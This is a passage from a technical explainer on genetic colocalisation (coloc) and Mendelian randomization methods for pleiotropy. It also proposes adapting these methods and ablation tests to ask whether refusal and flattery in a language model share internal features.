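- H1: only trait 1 has one.
- H2: only trait 2 has one.
- H3: both traits have one, and the two variants are different.
- H4: both traits have one, and it is the same variant.

The method takes as input a Bayes factor for each variant and trait, which researchers can calculate from GWAS results as they do for fine-mapping. Let Aᵢ be variant *i*'s Bayes factor for trait 1 and Bᵢ its Bayes factor for trait 2. Researchers also supply three prior probabilities: p₁ that a given variant affects only trait 1, p₂ that it affects only trait 2, and p₁₂ that it affects both.

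Jesse, Riet and Alasoo (2026), in *Ultra-fast genetic colocalisation across millions of association signals*, give the support for each hypothesis in logarithms. In ordinary numbers, the formulas are

- H0: 1
- H1: p₁ ΣAᵢ
- H2: p₂ ΣBᵢ
- H3: p₁p₂ (ΣAᵢ · ΣBᵢ − ΣAᵢBᵢ)
- H4: p₁₂ ΣAᵢBᵢ

where Σ means a sum over all the variants. In the formula for H3, multiplying the two sums covers every way to pick one variant for each trait, and subtracting ΣAᵢBᵢ removes the cases where both picks are the same variant. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is its support divided by the total for all five.

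Suppose a region has four candidates, and the priors are the common defaults of p₁ = p₂ = 10⁻⁴ and p₁₂ = 10⁻⁵. The Bayes factors for trait 1 are 100,000, 10, 1 and 1. In the first column of the table, trait 2 has the same Bayes factors. In the other two columns, trait 2 has Bayes factors of 1, 1, 10 and 100,000, so its strongest candidate is the fourth instead of the first.

| | Same candidate strongest | Different candidates strongest | Different candidates strongest, p₁₂ = 10⁻⁴ |
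|---|---|---|---|
| Support for H0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support for H1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Support for H2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Support for H3 | 0.02 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Support for H4 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Probability of H3 | 0.0000002 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Probability of H4 | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In the last column, making p₁₂ ten times larger raises the probability of H4 from 0.02 to 0.14, although the data are the same.

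### How much the priors decide

A little algebra shows how the priors and the data combine. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be variant *i*'s PIPs for the two traits, calculated as for a single cause, and let C = Σxᵢyᵢ. C is the probability that the two causes would coincide if we drew each one independently from its own PIPs. Then

odds of H4 over H3 = [p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)] × [C / (1 − C)]

With the default priors, the first factor is 1,000. H4 is therefore more probable than H3 as soon as C exceeds about 0.001.

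Some geneticists use C by itself as a faster test. Jesse and colleagues calculated C and the probability of H4 for about 200 million pairs of signals, and looked for the threshold of C above which the probability of H4 was always at least 0.8. The threshold was 0.01 for p₁₂ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 for 10⁻⁶ and about 0.3 for 10⁻⁷. The odds formula predicts similar values. For example, at C = 0.01 and p₁₂ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the odds are 500 × 0.01/0.99, or about 5 to 1.

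The prior matters most when many variants fit equally well. Giambartolomei and colleagues found 98 variants strongly associated with LDL cholesterol at the gene ANGPTL3, and the gene's activity showed a similar pattern. The probability of H4 was 91% with one value of p₁₂ and 49% with a value ten times smaller. If all 98 variants fitted both traits equally well, C would be 1/98, and the odds formula would give 91% and 51%. Nearly all of the apparent evidence for a shared variant therefore came from the prior.

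The defaults for p₁ and p₂ have some empirical support. Wallace (2020) notes in *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses* that the largest GWASs find roughly 100 to 1,000 associations among about 2 million common variants, or between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per variant. The default for p₁₂ is harder to justify. In Wallace's simulations, the default of 10⁻⁵ sometimes supported H4 when the traits had different causes, especially in small samples, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ was more reliable. Yet 22 of the 25 applied studies from 2018 that Wallace examined had kept the defaults.

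Even this twofold difference can change conclusions. *Integrating Genetic and Single‐Cell Genomic Data to Reveal Brain Cell‐Specific Regulation* (Gui, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used the defaults to test 47 links between a gene's activity in one type of brain cell and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For 12 of them, the probability of H4 was at least 0.8, the usual threshold. Halving p₁₂ halves the support for H4 and changes nothing else. After this adjustment to the published probabilities, only 7 of the 12 links still meet the threshold.

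The prior odds also depend on the size of the region. With *n* variants, there are *n* ways for the traits to share a cause (H4) but *n*(*n* − 1) ways for them to have different ones (H3). Under the default priors, H4 starts out 333 times as probable as H3 in a region with four variants. The two are equally probable at about 1,000 variants, and H3 is more probable in larger regions. Wallace recommends checking the result under a range of priors, which takes almost no extra computation because the Bayes factors stay the same.

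### Weak data and multiple causes

A low probability for H4 may only mean that there is too little data. Suppose trait 1 has the same Bayes factors as before, but the study of trait 2 was small and yielded Bayes factors of 5, 1, 1 and 1. H4 then has a probability of 0.31 and H3 has 0.0002. H1 has most of the rest, 0.62, because there is little evidence that trait 2 has a cause in the region.

Gui and colleagues label 19 of their results "weak", but not all of these are uncertain for the same reason. For SNORC in astrocytes, H3 had a probability of 0.52 and H4 0.46, so both traits clearly had a cause in the region, but it was unclear whether they shared it. For MED30 in excitatory neurons, H4 had a similar probability of 0.45, but H3 had only 0.05. The main alternative, at 0.50, was that the region affected only one of the traits. More data on the other trait would help with MED30, while resolving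 SNORC would also require a way to separate correlated variants.

Multiple causes are a more serious problem, because the basic version of coloc mostly compares the strongest signal for each trait. In *A more accurate method for colocalisation analysis allowing for multiple causal variants*, Wallace (2021) solves this by first running SuSiE, the fine-mapping method described earlier, on each trait. Coloc then compares every signal for one trait with every signal for the other, so two signals for one trait and three for the other require six comparisons.

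In one of Wallace's simulations, variant A affected both traits and variant B affected only the second. An older approach, which removes the strongest signal and runs coloc again, gave H4 a probability above 0.8 both times, as if trait 1's only cause matched two different causes of trait 2. With SuSiE, the probability was above 0.9 for variant A and below 0.0001 for variant B, which correctly indicates that the traits share only A.

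Real data can show an even larger difference. Near the gene BCAT2, Jesse and colleagues found five separate signals for blood levels of certain amino acids. The basic version of coloc found no match with any gene's activity, but with fine-mapping first, it found 22 matches, involving four of the five signals. But such regions are a minority, and across two large datasets, fine-mapping first increased the number of regions with a match by only about 18%.

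When a study is small, fine-mapping can also merge two causes into a single signal. That signal may then match two signals from a larger study that don't match each other. Jesse and colleagues looked for such contradictions among 636,057 signals for gene activity, grouping signals that matched directly or through others. About 7.3% of the groups contained a contradiction when p₁₂ was 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2.5% when it was 10⁻⁶. Similarly, flattery and formality may not share a cause even if each appears to share one with refusal.

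### What a shared variant does not show

H4 is the hypothesis that one variant causes both associations, but it doesn't specify how that variant affects the two traits. Vertical and horizontal pleiotropy can both result in a high probability for H4, so coloc cannot distinguish between them.

Giambartolomei and colleagues warn that a high probability for H4 measures correlation rather than causality. They point to the region around SORT1, where a single variant seems to change the activity of several genes. All of those genes will appear to share a cause with cholesterol, even if only one of them affects it.

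The way researchers measure a trait can also create a match. Jesse and colleagues found a probability of 0.998 that bacterial pneumonia shares a variant with the processing of CRP, the gene for C-reactive protein. The protein can bind to bacteria, so it could conceivably affect infection. But doctors also use its level in the blood to distinguish bacterial from viral infections. Jesse and colleagues think the variant is much more likely to change who is diagnosed with bacterial pneumonia than who gets it.

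### Genetic correlation

Coloc examines one region at a time. Genetic correlation summarises the whole genome in a single number, the correlation across people between the genetic contributions to two traits. It can be high even if the traits share no causal variants. Suppose in each of many regions, one variant affects trait 1 and a neighbouring variant affects trait 2 by the same amount and in the same direction. If the correlation between the two variants is always 0.9, the genetic correlation is also 0.9. Given enough data, coloc would find H3 in every region.

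Wallace (2020) derives a limit that seems to contradict this:

|r_g| ≤ p₁₂ / √(q₁q₂), where q₁ = p₁ + p₁₂ and q₂ = p₂ + p₁₂

Here r_g is the genetic correlation. The limit counts only the contribution of shared variants, so it holds only if the separate variants are uncorrelated. In that case, if the traits share no variants, p₁₂ is zero and r_g should be zero too. Where that assumption is reasonable, the limit is a useful check on the priors. The default priors imply a genetic correlation of at most 0.09, which is too low for closely related traits.

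Traits can also share many variants without being genetically correlated. If half of the shared variants push the traits in the same direction and half in opposite directions, their contributions to the correlation cancel out. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* (Koch and Sunyaev, 2021), a review of evolutionary models, describes another possibility, in which each variant that affects a trait also affects a second trait, and the second trait differs from variant to variant. Pleiotropy would then be everywhere, but no pair of traits would have a measurable genetic correlation.

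For a network, the closest equivalent is to ablate each attention head in turn, record the effects on refusal and on flattery, and correlate the two lists. A high correlation would show that the behaviours depend on the same heads, but not whether they depend on the same directions within those heads.

### Overlapping circuits

Interpretability researchers usually look for shared causes by comparing circuits. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find one circuit for each behaviour and calculate the Jaccard index, the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

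Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits that GPT2-Medium uses for two tasks. One was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom ate, Tom handed the bill to" with the name that occurs only once. The other was to read a list of coloured objects and give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detected a repeated word and late "mover" heads copied the answer. The circuits differed mainly in the middle, where "inhibition" heads steered the mover heads away from the wrong name in the names task, and other heads steered them towards the right colour in the colours task.

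The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues forced four heads from the names circuit, three of them inhibition heads, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the intervention used the researchers' knowledge of which colours were wrong. The change in the mover heads downstream is better evidence of a shared mechanism. They paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit. This shows that the inhibition and mover heads can work together on the colours task, although without the intervention the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance.

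Two other tasks, one about dates and one about capital cities, shared only 17% to 25% of their components with these circuits, so high overlap was not inevitable. The overlap between the original two tasks was also lower in larger models. Their ten most important heads had five in common in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Many of the heads in GPT2-XL still did similar jobs in both tasks, so the model may carry out the same procedure with different components.

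More recent work shows that the answer depends heavily on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks and five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. When the parts were single neurons, a task's own circuit mattered much more to it than other tasks' circuits did. Pleiotropy is likewise more common among genes than among variants.

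The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, so circuits for different tasks can overlap more than two circuits for the same task.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared connections instead of components and found that arithmetic and grammar used largely separate circuits across five models. Sums used similar circuits whether they were written in digits or words, but calculating an expression used a different circuit from merely spelling it out. Comparing connections probably explains some of the disagreement with Li and Subramani. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared more components than connections, so the same components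 may pass information along different routes.

Overlap also says little about whether a circuit works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives a striking example from the names task. An automated method found a circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit researchers had found by hand, yet it reproduced none of the model's performance. Kisako and colleagues therefore also test whether task B's circuit can perform task A. They run the model on a task A input, but every connection outside B's circuit carries the value it would have on an altered input with a different answer. The score is the average of

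(m_mixed − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

where *m* measures the model's preference for the right answer. If *m* is 4 on the original input, −4 on the altered one and 2 in the mixed run, the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

This is better evidence than overlap, but a high score still has several possible explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that if circuit A can do circuit B's task but B can't do A's, one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds that when both tasks have yes-or-no answers, the shared part may only produce the yes or no. Similarly, the match in the pneumonia case may come from how doctors record the trait.

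Circuit overlap can still help predict performance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared the most important 1% of units for sums written in digits with those for sums written in English words, across 13 models. The average Jaccard index was 0.145, while two random sets of that size would have about 0.005. Models with more overlap were better at the English sums (r = 0.75). *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) likewise found a small core of neurons shared by sums in symbols, code and word problems. These results are consistent with a shared mechanism, but better models might have more overlap for some other reason.

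### Coloc for a network

Coloc compares a shared cause with two separate causes that tend to occur together, which none of these overlap scores does. It also has three outcomes for "not enough evidence". Nobody appears to have applied it to a neural network, so what follows is a proposal. Three parts of the method would need replacing.

The first is the region, which could be a group of correlated features, as in fine-mapping. Researchers should fix the groups before looking at either behaviour, since the number of candidate features affects the odds of a shared cause.

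The priors would also have to change, because the genetic defaults could be badly wrong for a network. Researchers could estimate new ones by ablating a random sample of features. Suppose that of 1,000 features, 18 affect only refusal, 28 affect only flattery and 2 affect both. Then p₁ = 0.018, p₂ = 0.028 and p₁₂ = 0.002, so p₁₂/(p₁p₂) is about 4. With the genetic defaults, this ratio is 1,000, which would overstate the odds of a shared cause by a factor of about 250.

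An estimate based on two features is very rough, so researchers would need a larger sample and should try a range of values. Even with the better priors, H4 can reach the 0.8 threshold with no evidence that favours it over H3. For example, if two features always activate together and fit both behaviours equally well, C is 0.5 and the odds of H4 are about 4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.8.

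Priors could also differ between features. In *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis*, Pullin and Wallace (2025) give each variant its own prior, based for example on its distance from the gene. The gains were modest, with the share of known matches that coloc found at the 0.8 threshold rising by at most 0.04. For a network, researchers could give higher priors to features with large estimated intervention effects, as suggested above for fine-mapping, but this is unlikely to make up for weak data.

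The Bayes factors could come from ablations. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.1. Then z = 5, and with *q* = 0.9 the formula from the fine-mapping section gives a Bayes factor of about 24,000. A feature with an effect of 0.1 and the same standard error has z = 1 and a Bayes factor of 0.5, which is slight evidence against it.

Coloc multiplies the Bayes factors for the two traits, which assumes that the errors in the two studies are independent. Giambartolomei and colleagues therefore assume that the two studies use different people. Similarly, a researcher should measure refusal and flattery on different prompts. Otherwise a few unusual prompts could distort both effects and make the two behaviours appear to share a cause.

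Ablation also removes much of the need for coloc, because it changes one feature and leaves its correlated neighbours mostly unchanged. If ablating every candidate is easy, the researcher can see directly which features affect which behaviour. Coloc would be most useful when each measurement takes a lot of work, such as a human rating of a long conversation. Researchers could first run it on unablated data to find which pairs of behaviours are worth testing.

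### An ablation test for H3 and H4

Suppose coloc can't settle which of two correlated features, A and B, causes refusal or which causes flattery. A is the best candidate for refusal, but B is almost as good, and the two are about equal for flattery. The researcher suspects either that A causes both behaviours or that A causes refusal and B causes flattery, and these hypotheses predict different results.

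| | Ablate A | Ablate B |
|---|---|---|
| H4: A causes both | Refusal and flattery both change | Neither changes |
| H3: A causes refusal, B causes flattery | Only refusal changes | Only flattery changes |

The test would go as follows:

1. Collect two sets of new prompts that activate both features. One contains requests the model normally refuses. The other contains mediocre essays for it to assess, which it never refuses.
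2. Choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.1 in the log-odds of refusing or of praising the essay.
3. Ablate A alone and B alone on both sets, removing only the part of each direction that is at right angles to the other.
4. Repeat with random directions, making changes of the same size, to measure general disruption.

The second set avoids one kind of vertical effect. A model that refuses a request has no chance to flatter the user, so on mixed prompts a feature that affects only refusal would also seem to affect flattery.

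To support H3, the researcher needs an estimate of how ablating A affects flattery that is precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.1. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small study would often produce one under H4 too. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, about 1,100 prompts give a standard error of 0.03, so an estimate near zero would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. H3 also requires that ablating B changes flattery. Otherwise, a third feature could be the cause.

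Li and Subramani use a similar design for whole circuits. They ablate the components that two tasks share, then those found only in the first task's circuit, then those found only in the second's, and measure how each ablation affects accuracy. This shows which set matters, but a shared attention head could still contain a separate direction for each task.

A learned feature can hide the same problem. If the autoencoder has merged two directions into feature A, ablating A will change both behaviours and the result will look like H4. A researcher could check by training a larger autoencoder on the same layer and, if A splits into two features, rerunning the test on the pair.

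## Mendelian randomization when some instruments are pleiotropic

Colocalization can show that one variant affects both cholesterol and heart disease, but not how much lowering people's cholesterol would reduce heart disease. Comparing people with high and low cholesterol doesn't show this either, because they also differ in diet, exercise and many other respects. Mendelian randomization (MR) instead compares people with different alleles. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, so inheriting a variant that raises cholesterol is somewhat like being randomly assigned, in a trial, to slightly higher cholesterol for life.

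*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* (Burgess, Foley and Zuber, 2018) illustrates this with C-reactive protein, whose level in the blood correlates with the risk of coronary heart disease. Each copy of one allele of the gene that encodes the protein lowers that level by 0.169 standard deviations. If the protein caused heart disease, people with the allele should have less of it. But each copy multiplies the odds of disease by 0.999, with a 95% interval of 0.980 to 1.019, so a drug that lowered the protein would probably not prevent heart disease.

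### What makes an instrument valid

A variant used in this way is called an instrument, and it must meet three conditions:

- Relevance: it is associated with the suspected cause.
- Independence: it is not associated with any confounder, meaning anything that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome.
- Exclusion restriction: it affects the outcome only through the suspected cause.

The exclusion restriction allows vertical pleiotropy but forbids horizontal pleiotropy. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2016) points out that researchers can fully test only relevance, because the other two conditions involve every possible confounder, including unmeasured ones. *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies* (Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith, 2018) calls the absence of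 horizontal pleiotropy an unprovable assumption.

C-reactive protein also shows how the exclusion restriction can fail. Variants in several other genes affect the protein's level. Near the gene IL6R, the allele that raises the level is associated with a higher risk of heart disease, but near APOC1 and LEPR, the allele that raises it is associated with a lower risk. The protein can't both cause and prevent the disease, so at least some of these variants must affect the heart in other ways. Burgess and colleagues therefore trust only the variants in the protein's own gene. Cholesterol, blood pressure and body weight have no gene of their own, so researchers have to combine many variants from across the genome, some of which are likely to be pleiotropic.

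### Combining instruments

Let γⱼ be the effect of variant *j* on the suspected cause, which is the instrument's strength, and let Γⱼ be its total effect on the outcome. Both come from GWAS tables, often from two separate groups of people. If τ is the effect of the suspected cause on the outcome, then

Γⱼ = αⱼ + τγⱼ

where αⱼ is the direct effect, meaning everything that reaches the outcome by another route. Dividing by the strength gives the ratio estimate:

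Γⱼ / γⱼ = τ + αⱼ / γⱼ

For a valid instrument, αⱼ is zero and the ratio equals τ. The usual way to combine several ratios is the inverse-variance weighted (IVW) estimate,

τ_IVW = Σ(γⱼΓⱼ / σⱼ²) / Σ(γⱼ² / σⱼ²)

where σⱼ is the standard error of Γⱼ. This is an average of the ratios in which strong and precisely measured instruments count for more. On a plot of Γ against γ, it is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

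When the instruments are valid, their ratios should agree apart from chance. Burgess and colleagues show eight variants in different gene regions that affect LDL cholesterol through different mechanisms. All eight link higher cholesterol to more heart disease, and by similar amounts per unit of cholesterol. Cochran's Q measures the disagreement:

Q = Σ (γⱼ² / σⱼ²)(Γⱼ/γⱼ − τ_IVW)²

If every instrument is valid, Q should be close to the number of instruments minus one.

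Suppose five instruments have strengths 1 to 5 and equal standard errors, the true effect τ is 0.5, and, for simplicity, there is no sampling error. The table shows three patterns of direct effects. In the uniform pattern, every instrument has a direct effect of 0.5. In the outlier pattern, only the strongest instrument has a direct effect, of 3. In the proportional pattern, each direct effect is 0.3 times the instrument's strength. Each entry is the total effect on the outcome, with the ratio estimate in brackets.

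| Strength | Uniform | Outlier | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.5 (0.50) | 0.8 (0.80) |
| 2 | 1.5 (0.75) | 1.0 (0.50) | 1.6 (0.80) |
| 3 | 2.0 (0.67) | 1.5 (0.50) | 2.4 (0.80) |
| 4 | 2.5 (0.63) | 2.0 (0.50) | 3.2 (0.80) |
| 5 | 3.0 (0.60) | 5.5 (1.10) | 4.0 (0.80) |
| IVW estimate | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The IVW estimate is too high in all three patterns. It would be right only if the direct effects were all zero or canceled out. The proportional pattern is the most worrying because the ratios agree perfectly, so Q is zero and doesn't reveal the bias.

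### MR-Egger

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, borrowed a solution from meta-analysis, where Egger's test checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. In MR, weak instruments play the part of small studies, since a given direct effect distorts the ratio more when γⱼ is small. The method, MR-Egger, fits the same line as IVW but doesn't force it through the origin:

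Γⱼ = τ₀ + τ_E γⱼ + error

The intercept τ₀ estimates the average direct effect, and the slope τ_E estimates the causal effect. A nonzero intercept is a sign of directional pleiotropy, in which the direct effects tend to shift the outcome in the same direction. In the uniform pattern, the intercept and slope are both 0.5, so MR-Egger recovers the true values even though no instrument is valid.

In general, with equal standard errors, the slope is

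τ_E = τ + cov(α, γ) / var(γ)

so it is correct when direct effects are unrelated to strength. This is the InSIDE assumption, short for "instrument strength independent of direct effect", and it takes the place of the exclusion restriction. The outlier pattern violates it because the only direct effect belongs to the strongest instrument. The slope is then 1.10, further from the truth than IVW, and the intercept is −1.2, although the average direct effect is actually +0.6.

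Bowden and colleagues tested MR-Egger on simulated studies with 25 instruments and no causal effect. When the direct effects were all positive but unrelated to instrument strength, IVW wrongly found a causal effect in 29% of studies with 250 people and 79% of studies with 1,000. MR-Egger did so in 5% to 6%, about the rate expected by chance. But when there was a true effect of 0.05, with valid instruments and 1,000 people, MR-Egger detected it in only 35% of studies, compared with 98% for IVW.

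The low power comes from the free intercept. IVW's precision depends on Σγⱼ², while MR-Egger's depends on Σ(γⱼ − γ̄)², where γ̄ is the average instrument strength. These sums are 55 and 10 in the five-instrument example, so with the same noise MR-Egger's standard error is about 2.3 times as large. If all the instruments were equally strong, MR-Egger could not give an estimate.

The 2015 paper also reanalysed two published studies. For the effect of height on lung capacity, based on 180 variants, the IVW estimate was 0.59 and the MR-Egger estimate was 0.60, with an MR-Egger intercept near zero. For the effect of systolic blood pressure on coronary artery disease, based on 29 variants, the estimates differed. Each extra unit of pressure multiplied the odds of disease by an estimated 1.055 with IVW (p = 4 × 10⁻⁶) and 1.015 with MR-Egger (p = 0.64).

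Randomised trials show that lowering blood pressure prevents heart disease, and MR-Egger's confidence interval was wide enough to include the effect found in those trials, so its result is not good evidence that high blood pressure is harmless. Bowden and colleagues suggested that the weaker variants' effects might be exaggerated because the original researchers had chosen them for their strong associations in overlapping data. That could tilt the regression line even without pleiotropy.

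### Can researchers check InSIDE?

InSIDE is plausible when the direct effects have nothing to do with the suspected cause. Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, argue that it will almost certainly fail when several variants act through confounders. Suppose the suspected cause of heart disease is blood pressure, and some variants affect body weight, which influences both. Variants with larger effects on weight will have larger effects on blood pressure, making them stronger instruments, but they will also have larger direct effects on heart disease. Geneticists call this correlated pleiotropy, and the proportional pattern is its extreme form.

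In 2017, Slob and colleagues proposed testing InSIDE by using the IVW estimate to calculate each variant's direct effect, then checking whether the direct effects correlated with strength. Bowden (2017) replied in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* that the test is circular, because pleiotropy biases the IVW estimate. In the uniform pattern, the true direct effects are all 0.5, so InSIDE holds. But subtracting the IVW estimate of 0.64 times the strength from each outcome effect gives 0.36, 0.23, 0.09, −0.05 and −0.18, which correlate perfectly with strength. Using the MR-Egger slope instead would not help, because the correlation would then be zero by construction.

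Bowden also accepted the letter's point that MR-Egger can be more biased than IVW when InSIDE fails. He recommended checking two statistics before relying on MR-Egger. The first, I², should be close to 1, which indicates that the instruments' strengths are varied and precisely measured. The second, Q_R, is the scatter around the MR-Egger line divided by the scatter around the IVW line. If Q_R is near 1, MR-Egger fits no better than IVW and there is little reason to prefer it.

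Neither check tests InSIDE. In the outlier pattern Q_R is 0.73, so MR-Egger fits somewhat better than IVW but gives a worse estimate. In Bowden's view, testing InSIDE requires some kind of external data.

### Which allele to count

Another weakness of MR-Egger is that its result depends on which of a variant's two alleles geneticists choose to count. Switching alleles reverses the signs of both γⱼ and Γⱼ. This doesn't affect IVW, which multiplies the two together, but it changes the MR-Egger line.

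In the uniform pattern, suppose the study counts the other allele for the instruments with strengths 2 and 4. Their points move to (−2, −1.5) and (−4, −2.5). The underlying data are the same, but the MR-Egger slope rises from 0.50 to 0.64, so the estimate is biased again. The intercept falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so it barely indicates the pleiotropy.

The standard solution is to count whichever allele raises the suspected cause, so that every γⱼ is positive. Burgess and Thompson recommend this because it gives everyone the same answer and may make directional pleiotropy easier to detect. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022), in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*, object that that answer may still be wrong. If direct effects are unrelated to strength under some other, unknown choice of alleles, switching to the standard choice would usually create a correlation between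 them. In their simulations, the resulting bias persisted with larger samples and more instruments.

They also applied MR-Egger to 48 pairs of a risk factor and a disease. After correction for multiple testing, 7 pairs were significant with the standard choice of alleles and 17 with the alleles as listed in the original data. For fasting glucose and stroke, the estimate was −0.44 (p = 0.047) with the standard choice and 0.17 (p = 0.010) with the original one. The conclusion can therefore depend on an assumption that few readers of an MR study would notice, though these results don't show which choice is right.

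### Medians and modes

Other methods assume that some instruments are fully valid but don't require the researcher to know which. The simplest takes the median of the ratio estimates. If more than half of the instruments are valid, their ratios all approach τ as the amount of data grows, so the median does too. This holds no matter why the other instruments are invalid or how far off their ratios are.

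The simple median treats a weak instrument the same as a strong one. In their 2016 paper, Bowden and colleagues proposed a weighted median, which works as follows:

1. Sort the ratio estimates from smallest to largest.
2. Give each a weight wⱼ proportional to γⱼ²/σⱼ², with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Place each ratio at position pⱼ = sⱼ − wⱼ/2, where sⱼ is the sum of the weights up to and including its own.
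4. Read off the value at position 0.5, interpolating between neighbours if necessary.

The weighted median assumes that at least half of the weight comes from valid instruments. In the outlier pattern, the simple median is exactly 0.50. The weighted median is less secure because the invalid instrument carries 25/55, or 45%, of the weight. The assumption still holds, but with so few instruments, interpolation can pull the estimate as high as 0.66, depending on how the software orders the four tied ratios. If the invalid instrument had a strength of 6, it would carry 55% of the weight and the assumption would fail.

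In the uniform pattern, no instrument is valid, and the simple median (0.67) and weighted median (0.62) do no better than IVW.

A mode-based estimate can work even when most instruments are invalid. It looks for the value around which the ratios cluster most densely, by finding the peak of

f(x) = Σ wⱼ K((x − Γⱼ/γⱼ) / h)

where K is a bell-shaped curve and *h* sets its width. The assumption is that the largest group of instruments with the same ratio is the valid one. If four of ten instruments are valid and the other six are all wrong by different amounts, the mode will find the right answer and the median may not. But if the six all act through the same confounder, their ratios may agree with each other, and the mode will then pick the wrong group.

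### Removing outliers

MR-PRESSO, a popular method in applied studies, tries to find the invalid instruments and discard them. For each instrument, it calculates the IVW estimate from all the others, τ₋ⱼ, and measures how badly this predicts the instrument's effect on the outcome:

RSS = Σ (Γⱼ − τ₋ⱼγⱼ)² / σⱼ²

*Causality of anthropometric markers associated with polycystic ovarian syndrome*, a study that used the method, describes its three steps. A global test checks for pleiotropy by comparing the total across all instruments with what chance would produce. An outlier test then finds and removes outlying instruments, and a distortion test checks whether removing them changed the estimate.

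In the outlier pattern, the strongest instrument has an outcome effect of 5.5, but the other four predict 2.5. This error of 3 is about twice the next largest. Removing that instrument brings the estimate back to 0.50. In the uniform pattern, no error exceeds 0.37, and removing the instrument with the largest error changes the estimate only from 0.64 to 0.63.

MR-PRESSO is meant to deal with pleiotropy, but it makes strong assumptions. *Smoking, alcohol consumption, diabetes, body mass index, and peptic ulcer risk* says the method assumes that InSIDE holds, that direct effects balance out, and that at least half of the variants are valid. *A practical guide for nephrologist peer reviewers* (2025) adds that the results can be sensitive to the outlier-detection settings.

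A related approach gives each instrument its own direct effect and penalises the total, in the same way that the lasso penalises regression coefficients. It minimises

Σ (Γⱼ − αⱼ − τγⱼ)² / σⱼ² + λ Σ|αⱼ|

A very large λ forces every αⱼ to zero and gives the IVW estimate. As λ shrinks, the method allows more instruments to have direct effects, and the researcher can see how the estimate changes.

Discarding outliers may also waste information. *Exploiting horizontal pleiotropy to search for causal pathways* instead uses them to look for additional causes of the outcome. If a variant affects the outcome more than the suspected cause can explain, the other traits it affects are candidates.

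### Correlated pleiotropy

CAUSE, a method from 2020, addresses the case where some variants act through a shared factor, such as body weight in the earlier example. It relies on a difference that MR Dictionary's *MR-CAUSE* explains. If the suspected cause really affects the outcome, then every variant that affects the cause should also affect the outcome, and in proportion. If a shared factor is responsible, only the variants that act through that factor will show this pattern. The model is

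Γⱼ = (τ + Zⱼη)γⱼ + αⱼ

where Zⱼ is 1 for variants that act through the shared factor and 0 for the rest, and η is the extra slope that the factor adds. CAUSE compares a version in which τ is zero with one in which τ can take any value. It reports evidence for a causal effect only if the second version predicts the data better.

Suppose there is no causal effect and a third of the variants act through the shared factor. On a plot of Γ against γ, that third would lie along a sloping line and the rest would scatter around Γ = 0. IVW would average the two groups and give a nonzero effect estimate, while CAUSE could attribute the slope to the shared factor.

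This works only if the shared factor is limited to a subset. In the proportional pattern, all five instruments lie on one line with a slope of 0.8. A causal effect of 0.8 fits this, but so does an effect of 0.5 plus a shared factor that adds 0.3 to the slope for every variant. No analysis of these numbers could distinguish the two. According to Open MR Project's *CAUSE*, the method accounts for weak instruments and for overlap between the two groups of people, but not for differences in ancestry or for confounding in the original GWASs.

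### Estimating effects in both directions

Two traits can also affect each other. Researchers usually handle this by running MR once in each direction, but the choice of instruments can then produce a false result. Suppose trait 1 affects trait 2, but trait 2 doesn't affect trait 1. Any variant that affects trait 1 also affects trait 2, so it may be chosen as an instrument for trait 2. Its large effect on trait 1 will then look like evidence that trait 2 affects trait 1.

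Li and Ye tackled this in 2025 by selecting a "focused" set of instruments for each direction. Mo and Zhao (2026), in *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization*, proposed a method that selects no instruments and doesn't need any of them to be valid. Let τ be the effect of trait 1 on trait 2 and ρ the effect of trait 2 on trait 1. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are a variant's direct effects on the two traits, then, leaving aside LD, its total effects are

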